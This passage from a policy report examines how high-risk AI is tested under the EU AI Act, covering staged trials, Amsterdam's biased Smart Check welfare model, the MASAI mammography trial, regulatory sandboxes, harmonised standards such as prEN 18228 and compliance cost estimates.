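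Volunteers are likely to be more careful than the average deployer, so the trial may make the template look better than it is. The trial would be more informative if two teams assessed the same system independently. If one team rated the risk to parents as low and the other as very high, the Commission would know that the result depends on who fills in the form.

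## Can a system be tried on real cases before it is approved?

The council's forecast that 14 parents a year will lose an interview is based on an experiment in which nobody's job was at stake. To find out whether its recruiters behave the same way when the vacancy is real, the council would have to use the tool on real applications, and applicants could then lose interviews because of the tool's mistakes.

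A developer can limit this harm by trying the system in steps, starting with those that affect nobody. For the CV tool, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the company does | What it can find out | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past cases | Runs the tool on the council's applications from last year | Whether the scores suit the council's applicants | Nobody loses an interview, but the company handles applicants' personal data |
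| Silent running | Scores new applications as they arrive, without showing anyone the scores | Whether the tool copes with current vacancies and file formats | Again, nobody loses an interview |
| Supervised pilot | Lets a few recruiters use the scores while someone checks their decisions | How recruiters use the tool on a working day | Applicants for the vacancies in the pilot |
| Randomised trial | Decides at random which applications recruiters read with the tool | How far the tool changes who gets an interview | Applicants in the group with the tool |
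| Staged launch | Sells the tool to five employers, then 20, then all 50 | Rare problems, and harms that build up across employers | Every applicant to those employers |

Replaying past cases takes few resources, but last year's applicants may not resemble this year's. Running the system silently on current cases avoids that problem, but can't show how recruiters react to a score they never see. Silent running can also cause harm. If a hospital silently tests a sepsis alarm and the alarm is right, a patient may miss treatment that a visible warning would have prompted.

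The number of people at risk rises steeply with each stage of live use. Suppose the company had not noticed the bias against career breaks. In a six-month pilot at the council, covering 1,000 applications, about seven parents would lose an interview. If the company went straight to all 50 employers and their recruiters behaved like the council's, about 700 parents would lose an interview in the first year.

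A pilot shows what recruiters do with the tool, but a randomised trial can also show what they would have done without it. The company could randomly assign applications to recruiters with or without the tool. It would also score the second group's applications, without showing recruiters the scores, to identify the qualified parents whom the tool would have marked down. The trial would need roughly 30 such parents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their interview rate from 75% to 40%. They make up 2% of applicants, so the trial needs about 3,000 applications, which is what three employers the size of the council would together receive in six months. If the rate did fall that far, about ten parents would lose an interview during the trial, which is a good reason to look for the bias with invented CVs first.

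A staged launch differs legally from the other steps because the company has already placed the tool on the market by the time it sells it to the first five employers. The company must therefore already meet whatever requirements apply. Launching in stages limits the damage from problems the tests missed, but it can't replace the tests.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam took several of these steps with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly examined the model, using code and results the city disclosed. The Pulitzer Center also published the main article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the data analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

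In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the screening from caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

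The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic origin. It also chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. But it trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice among the investigators could affect the scores.

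The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants, which made the test close to silent running. The model did not meet the city's standard. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

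A different measure would have suggested bias against Dutch applicants instead. About 40% of the model's flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the result depended on which definition of fairness the city chose.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

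To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, they did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against people with children.

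### The clients' objections

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022, before the city had the first bias results, the committee wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

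A bias test can't resolve that objection, because the objection would apply just as much to a model that treated every group alike. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city carried out a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review. Neither the objection nor these reviews stopped the pilot.

### What happened on live cases

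From June to August 2023, the corrected model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

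The extra investigations happened because a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 12% of 800 men and 14.6% of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in eight even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A pilot may therefore be too small to measure a model's bias even when it is large enough to show that the model performs badly.

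The published accounts also disagree about the pilot's design. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city had no human decisions from the same period to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from a different set of applicants.

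Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that a pilot of an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

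The pilot exposed the problems before the city had used the model for years. But the city seems to have gone straight from correcting the model to using it on live cases. If it had first silently run the corrected version on a few months of new applications, with the same consequence-free rechecks as before, it would probably have seen the reversed bias without putting anyone through an investigation.

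Stopping the pilot did not end discrimination either. The work went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### What the MASAI trial could measure

One of Amsterdam's difficulties was that nobody had an objective test of whether an application deserved investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, had a much more objective outcome to measure, because a cancer that screening misses usually becomes apparent later.

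The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, and a second also read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

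Earlier results had shown 29% more detected cancers in the AI group, without more false alarms and with 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. But a higher detection rate can be misleading, because some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and the system could still have missed dangerous ones.

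The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet on 31 January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

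Several headlines called this a 12% reduction, which overstates the evidence. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and it showed what it was designed to show, that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, and AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours. These results are encouraging but rest on even fewer cases.

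Even so, this is far stronger evidence than Amsterdam's. The groups differed only by chance and in how radiologists read the images, so the researchers could attribute the saved work to the AI. They could also find out what happened to women the system had classified as healthy, whereas a welfare office rarely learns about errors in applications it doesn't investigate.

The women needed two years of follow-up, and the result applies to version 1.7.0 of a product that was already on sale. A developer that updates its software every few months could not wait that long before each release. For the CV tool, the company could measure a quicker outcome, such as the share of qualified parents who get an interview, but it would still need its panel of recruiters to decide who is qualified.

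### The AI Act's rules for live trials

The AI Act calls a temporary trial of a system in its intended setting, outside a laboratory or simulation, testing in real-world conditions. A provider can run one before launch, alone or with employers and other deployers. *Article 60*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's amended text, sets the conditions, which include these:

- The provider writes a plan covering the trial's aims, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring, and sends it to the national market surveillance authority.
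- The authority approves the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.
- The provider registers the trial. Trials in policing, migration and border control go into a part of the EU database that the public can't see.
- The trial lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first.
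- Qualified people from the provider and the deployer oversee the trial.
- The people running it can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The provider must also report serious incidents, and suspend or end the trial if it can't reduce the danger immediately. It remains liable for any damage.

Article 61 adds that participants must give "freely-given informed consent" beforehand, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. The provider must explain the trial's purpose, its likely length and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. In law enforcement, a provider may proceed without consent if asking for it would make the trial impossible, but the trial must then not harm the people involved.

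Consent is the hardest condition to meet in hiring and welfare. An applicant who badly needs the job may agree for fear of looking uncooperative. The employer would have to offer an equally good way to apply without the tool and keep recruiters from knowing who chose it. People who consent may also differ from those who don't. If parents with career breaks tend to refuse, the trial will include few of the people the tool treats worst. A city testing a model like Smart Check under Article 60 would face the same problem, since applicants with something to hide have a reason to refuse.

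Reversing a decision is also harder in practice than in theory, because the council can do little for a rejected applicant once it has filled the post. To meet this condition, it would have to check the decisions before then.

The one-year time limit could also be an obstacle. A year is long enough to count interviews, but not to see whether the people an employer hired performed well. MASAI's main outcome took two years to measure.

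Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left these conditions largely unchanged but applied them to more systems. Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and benefits. It now also covers AI in products from Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, although existing rules on trials of those products still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states allow trials of products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a national framework. These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, but they need not include the one on reversing decisions. This may be because a car's movements cannot be undone. The omission makes the other safeguards more important.

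Few companies with an Annex III system have a strong reason to ask for such a trial yet. Until December 2027, the CV company can simply start selling its tool.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A company that wants more help can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where a public authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Under Article 57, the company and the authority agree on a plan, which may include a trial on live cases. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act.

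Article 58 requires the Commission to set common rules for sandboxes. Article 59 allows a sandbox to reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest in fields such as health or public services. But WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) points to the demanding condition that using the data must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. Under Article 59, a welfare office could therefore use old files to replay past cases, but not to decide whom to investigate.

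The 2026 amendment gave each member state another year, until 2 August 2027, to set up at least one sandbox. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had one running, with 12 high-risk systems, and 16 countries had not announced any plans. The amendment also makes the plan for a live trial part of the sandbox plan, so companies don't have to prepare two. And it allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model.

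Marcelin warns that companies might pick the country with the least demanding sandbox. The Commission's detailed rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026, should make this harder, because every authority must use the same criteria for admission. But the rules can't give a small authority the staff or expertise of a large one.

According to the same regulation's introductory text, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox doesn't amount to approval or create a presumption that the system meets the law. The authority writes an exit report, which those who later assess the system should take into account in the company's favour. A year in a sandbox may help the CV company get through its conformity assessment faster, but the company still has to do one.

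### Is a live trial already deployment?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, objected to using Smart Check "on real people" at all. Calling the system a pilot makes no difference to someone whose bank statements an investigator demands. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes the complaint more broadly, describing the AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation".

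Under the Act, a live trial doesn't count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, provided that it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or 60. A provider that skips the consent forms therefore loses this protection. The Act generally exempts research and testing before launch, but not trials in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling its trial research.

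This settles the legal question but not the moral one. Careful design is a better reply, because it can remove most of the harm. In a trial of the CV tool, one recruiter could read the applications with the tool and another without it, and the council could interview everyone either of them picks. No parent would lose an interview because of the tool, and the company could still compare the two lists. In a welfare trial, the city could investigate only people flagged by both the system and a caseworker. Either design takes extra staff time and may change behaviour, since a recruiter who knows that a colleague will catch mistakes may take less care.

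Another reply is that the old process also does harm. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than the caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. This is a fair point about Amsterdam, but it supports a trial only if the new system has a reasonable chance of being better, and only for questions that silent running can't answer. It also does little to win over the people involved. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

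A trial also needs someone willing to end it. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check against the wishes of people who had worked on it. Unlike him, the CV company would have customers to disappoint, because 50 employers would be waiting for its product. Before the first application arrives, the company should therefore write into the plan which results would end the trial, and give the council the power to end it without the company's agreement.

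## Which standards say how high-risk AI must be tested?

Before the CV company writes down which results would end its trial, it might look for a standard that already sets those limits. Many ordinary products have one. Under EN 1078, the European standard for bicycle helmets, testers drop a helmet with a dummy head inside so that it hits a flat steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second. The helmet fails if the head decelerates at more than 250 times the acceleration due to gravity. EN 1078 is a performance standard because it sets a pass mark. A process standard covers how a company should plan, run and record its tests, but the company chooses the pass mark.

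The European standards for high-risk AI are mostly process standards, partly because they have to cover so many uses. The same risk management standard will apply to software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. There is also no agreed unit for measuring the harms, whereas there is one for a blow to the head.

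Even a standard on measurement may not set a pass mark. The international standards bodies are working on ISO/IEC 4213, which covers how to measure performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. If two sellers of CV-screening tools calculated their error rates the same way, an employer could compare them, but each seller would still decide how many errors to accept.

### What a company gains by following a standard

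Since 1985, EU product laws have set general requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Their members are the national standards bodies of EU countries and some neighbours. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

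When a standard is finished, the Commission checks whether it reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, if a provider follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

A provider may show that it complies without following the standards. But the presumption is valuable because, as the Commission explains, it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If an authority suspected a problem with the CV tool, it would have to show that the company had broken the Act despite following the standard.

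This could cause problems where the standard lets the company set the pass mark. The authority might think the company's limit on wrongful rejections is far too high, but the company could reply that it chose the limit by the approved procedure. Courts have not yet decided how strong a defence that would be.

Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed there. It does not protect against a claim under discrimination law.

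### Who checks the result?

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Article 43 of the Act provides two routes, one in which the provider does the checking and one in which a notified body does. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.

| Type of high-risk system | Who does the assessment |
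|---|---|
| AI in regulated products that remain in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Generally the outside body that already has to assess the product |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if it has not | A notified body |
| All other systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, education, credit and benefits | The provider |

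For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The CV company would therefore assess its own tool. It would check that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that it designed the tool as the documents describe. It would then sign a declaration, add the CE mark and enter the tool in the EU database. No outsider has to look at the test results before the first sale, though an authority can ask for them later.

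A notified body examines the technical documentation and can have access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it can ask for more or run its own. A company that sells face recognition to an airport may have to have its system examined this way, but a company whose software screens 100,000 job applicants a year does not. This difference is hard to justify by the harm each system could do, but few organisations in Europe are qualified to examine such systems, and requiring them to examine every Annex III product could create a long queue.

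Because of the rule for biometrics, late standards also limit providers' options. Until the Commission has cited the relevant standards, a provider of biometric systems can't apply them in full, so it can't choose to check its own systems.

### One standard finished, the rest in progress

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to Marcelin's timeline for the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026, they had completed one harmonised standard for the Act. The others in this table are among those still in development. The July list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), by Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, does not separate them by stage.

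| Number | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. During an enquiry, the national bodies vote and collect comments from anyone who wishes to comment. The committee then revises the text, and the Commission reviews the final version before citing it. EN 18286 went to enquiry in autumn 2025 and took about a year to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would get there around May 2027, leaving the CV company about seven months before the Act's requirements apply to new tools. The other three standards may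 leave it less time.

The drafts also depend on one another. The May draft on risk management refers to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the list included a separate draft for each subject. A company that wants to prepare early can read the drafts but can't yet be sure how they will fit together.

EN 18286, the finished standard, covers the organisation more than its product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements for defining, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to decide how often to test. The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality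 management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

So the CV company can already obtain a presumption that its testing department is properly organised, but not one that covers its test results, because the Commission has cited no standards on risk, bias or oversight.

The European Commission decided against using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said that the standard's management system and the one the Act requires have basic differences in purpose and in what they mean by "risk". The Act is about risks to other people, even if the risk to the company is small. For example, a CV tool that rejects parents without anyone noticing might pose little risk to the company selling it unless someone sues.

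### From hazard to residual risk

The most important draft standard for testing is prEN 18228, published for enquiry as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It adapts product safety methods to cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Several of its terms come from ISO 14971, the standard that medical device makers use.

The company would begin by describing the tool's intended purpose and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it. It would then look for hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and work out how each could reach a person. The draft separates the steps between a hazard and a harm, which for the CV tool might look like this:

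- Hazard: the model gives lower scores to people with career breaks.
- Risk scenario: a qualified parent applies, the tool ranks the parent 15th, and a recruiter with one afternoon reads only the top ten CVs.
- Hazardous situation: the employer is about to fill its interview slots without anyone having read the parent's CV.
- Harm: the parent loses an interview.

Separating the steps is useful because it brings the recruiter into the analysis. An engineer who wrote down only "biased scores" might look for a fix only in the model. Working from the scenario, the engineer could also consider having the screen show more than ten names or hiding the order of the top thirty.

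Next, the company estimates the risk. It takes the probability from the earlier tests. The 700 parents a year who would lose an interview across all 50 employers are 0.7% of the 100,000 applicants. The company still has to use its judgement to decide how severe the harm is.

The company then compares the estimate with limits it has set for itself and reduces the risk if it exceeds them. Under Article 9 of the Act, it must first try to remove the risk through design, for instance by retraining the model. It should add protective measures for what it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Without this order, a company might only add a warning to the manual, which costs almost nothing.

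The draft calls for verifying each measure and then reassessing the remaining risk. Suppose 2% of applicants were wrongly marked down, and retraining cuts that share to 0.4%. If recruiters behave as before, 0.14% of applicants, or 140 people a year, will still lose an interview. If the company's limit for any single risk is 0.2%, this risk is now within the limit.

But the tool might also misread scanned CVs, undervalue foreign qualifications, penalise part-time work and overlook unusual job titles. If each of these faults denies an interview to another 0.14% of applicants, each passes too, but all five faults together bring the total back to 700 people. The draft therefore has a separate clause on overall residual risk, which the company must judge against criteria of its own.

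### What the testing clause covers

Clause 8 of the draft covers testing, with parts on the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. The draft defines a test plan as a written document that sets out the purpose of the tests and how and when the company will carry them out. The plan goes into the risk management file with the other records of the process. A completion report summarises the tests at the end.

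For the CV tool, a good plan would name the held-out applications, the panel of recruiters who label them, the groups to compare and the limit for each error rate. It would also describe the experiment with 90 recruiters. If the provider later drops an unfavourable comparison, anyone who checks the report against the plan can see that it is missing. This is a benefit of process standards, but when the provider assesses the tool itself, the only people who read both documents may be its own employees.

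The definitions cover more than the model. A "test item" can be a user guide, so the company could test whether recruiters understand the guide's instructions. Testing in real-world conditions can include a usability study. According to a note in the draft, performance depends on the conditions of use. The sepsis model is an example, since hospitals needed different alarm thresholds.

However, these notes mostly describe what testing can include. For example, a completion report "may contain statistical analysis". A firm could run a usability study with five friendly recruiters and truthfully say it had tested the tool with users. Whether an authority could object would depend on the requirements in the final clause and the separate standard for human oversight.

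The draft's definition of "state of the art" could also discourage better tests. Providers must take the state of the art into account when they decide whether a system is fit to sell. The draft defines it as what people generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Randomised experiments on over-reliance are still rare outside universities, so a company could argue that they are not yet accepted practice. The experiments may remain rare as long as companies can make this argument.

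### What the missing limit leaves open

In its scope, prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 has a nearly identical sentence. The CV company would therefore have to write its own criteria, and it could choose any of these:

| Criterion | Result for the original tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1% of all applicants lose an interview because of the tool | 0.7% | Acceptable |
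| Recruiters make at least as many correct decisions with the tool as without it | 80% with the tool, 75% without | Acceptable |
| The tool cuts no qualified applicant's chance of an interview by more than a fifth | From 75% to 40% for the parents it marks down, a cut of almost half | Unacceptable |

All three are numerical, and the company can set them in advance and an auditor can check them. The first two allow the company to sell the tool unchanged, but the third does not. The first averages the harm to parents over a large number of people who were never at risk. A manager under pressure to launch could prefer the first without falsifying anything.

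Annex C of the draft discusses fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interference with them. Annex D covers the evidence behind the criteria. But both annexes are "informative", which in a standard means that they contain guidance and no requirements, so a company could ignore Annex C and still follow the standard if it met the numbered clauses.

The Act should rule out the worst choices. Article 9 requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and the first criterion hardly seems to suit a tool that decides who gets considered for work. The result would probably also breach discrimination law. But these checks are likely to happen after launch, and only if somebody notices the problem.

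The final text may be stricter. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. It may well think that a standard under which the three criteria above are equally valid leaves too much room for arbitrary choices.

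A fixed number for every system would be worse, in my view of the evidence so far, but there is a middle way.

A standard just for hiring tools could at least specify which comparisons every seller must report, such as interview rates for qualified applicants with and without the tool. Employers and authorities could then debate the same figures, even if the standard didn't set a limit.

### Testing guidance outside the EU

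ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 is an international technical specification that gives an overview of how to test AI systems. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the general standards for software testing, to AI. Testers start from the risks and put the most effort where a failure would do the most damage. prEN 18228 also takes its definitions of testing from the 29119 series, so a company could use the two documents together without switching terms.

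The specification is another process document. It can help the CV company organise its tests, but it sets no limit on wrongful rejections, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity. It also differs in purpose from ISO/IEC 42005, which covers impact assessment.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn from practice what good testing involves. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and published the lessons that May.

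Deciding what to test was a large part of the work because the relevant risks depended on the application. Organisations seldom had suitable test data and often had to create it. Testers learned more by checking the steps inside an application than by checking only its final answer. Many used a language model to grade outputs. This saved time, but people had to check the grades.

These lessons would apply to the CV tool, whose maker also has to invent pairs of CVs and find out which feature lowers a score. But the participants were volunteers, and the pilot did not measure whether outside testers find more faults than a company's own staff. The pilot is better evidence that such partnerships are practical than that they make systems safer.

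### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that the harmonised standards they write form part of EU law. Although few people mind engineers setting the safety limits for a helmet, the consumer group BEUC thinks that standards bodies should not decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable in hiring. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that EU law bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

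The first argument for setting standards by expert consensus is that the work is difficult. The European Commission argues in its reply to the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists and knowledge of industry. Companies are also the main users of these specifications. A parliament could hardly write instructions for sampling CVs, and would struggle to revise them whenever the technology changed.

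The Commission also points to public controls. It issues the request, sends officials to observe meetings and reviews the finished text. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited. Large companies do not run all of the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the group drafting the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

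Critics reply that outsiders can't check who has influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

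The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That doesn't settle the dispute, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know whether any were. Membership is also a poor guide to who has the time to write the drafts. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles for groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms.

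In 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering standards only after it has cited them, and says that releasing working papers earlier would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

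Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. But it encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

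That seems sensible. Experts can do the technical work without keeping their employers secret, and a parent whom a CV tool rejects has good reason to want to know whether people who sell such tools wrote the rules for testing them. Publishing affiliations would do very little harm to the discussion, though publishing minutes might make some participants more guarded.

Opening the meetings would do less to answer BEUC's objection. prEN 18228 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the committee has partly avoided deciding how much harm to people's rights is tolerable. That leaves the decision to each provider, which is also private, answers to its shareholders and has no duty to hold a public enquiry. If standards bodies shouldn't set the limit, legislators or public authorities would have to, at least for uses such as hiring where the law already forbids the harm.

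The Commission proposed wider reforms in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), they are meant to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a voice. These aims may conflict, since a small firm or a charity needs time to read a draft, find an expert and send in comments.

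## How are the costs of testing weighed against the risks of deployment?

The company could test its CV tool for years and still not be certain the tool is safe. At some point it has to stop testing and either sell the tool or shelve it. No standard specifies when to stop, because providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. To decide sensibly when to stop, the company needs to know how much another test would cost and how likely the result is to change its decision about selling the tool.

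### What the published estimates include

Most published figures cover the cost of complying with the whole AI Act, and testing is only part of that. One of the earliest comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the research institute CEPS wrote with the consulting firms ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports the study's main estimate as 17% of total AI investment costs. If the CV tool cost €200,000 to develop, compliance would cost €34,000 at that rate.

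The Commission's impact assessment, from the same year, gave a lower estimate. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to delay the Act's requirements, repeats its figures. A company that follows standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000 for a high-risk system, and some systems would cost another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. About €8,000 of the €10,000 pays for keeping documentation and providing information. The remaining €2,000 would not buy much testing. The Commission presumably assumed that a well-run company tests its products anyway.

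*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a later range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills attributes it to the Commission but names no document, and the AI Act chapter of the 2025 working document does not contain it. According to Mills, the range covers the additional cost for systems already subject to product safety and quality management rules, and other systems will cost more. The CV tool has never been subject to such rules, so the company should not base its budget on this range.

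Industry groups have published much higher figures. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to a small or mid-sized firm at up to €400,000. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, cites up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that, and attributes both figures to the Commission's analysis.

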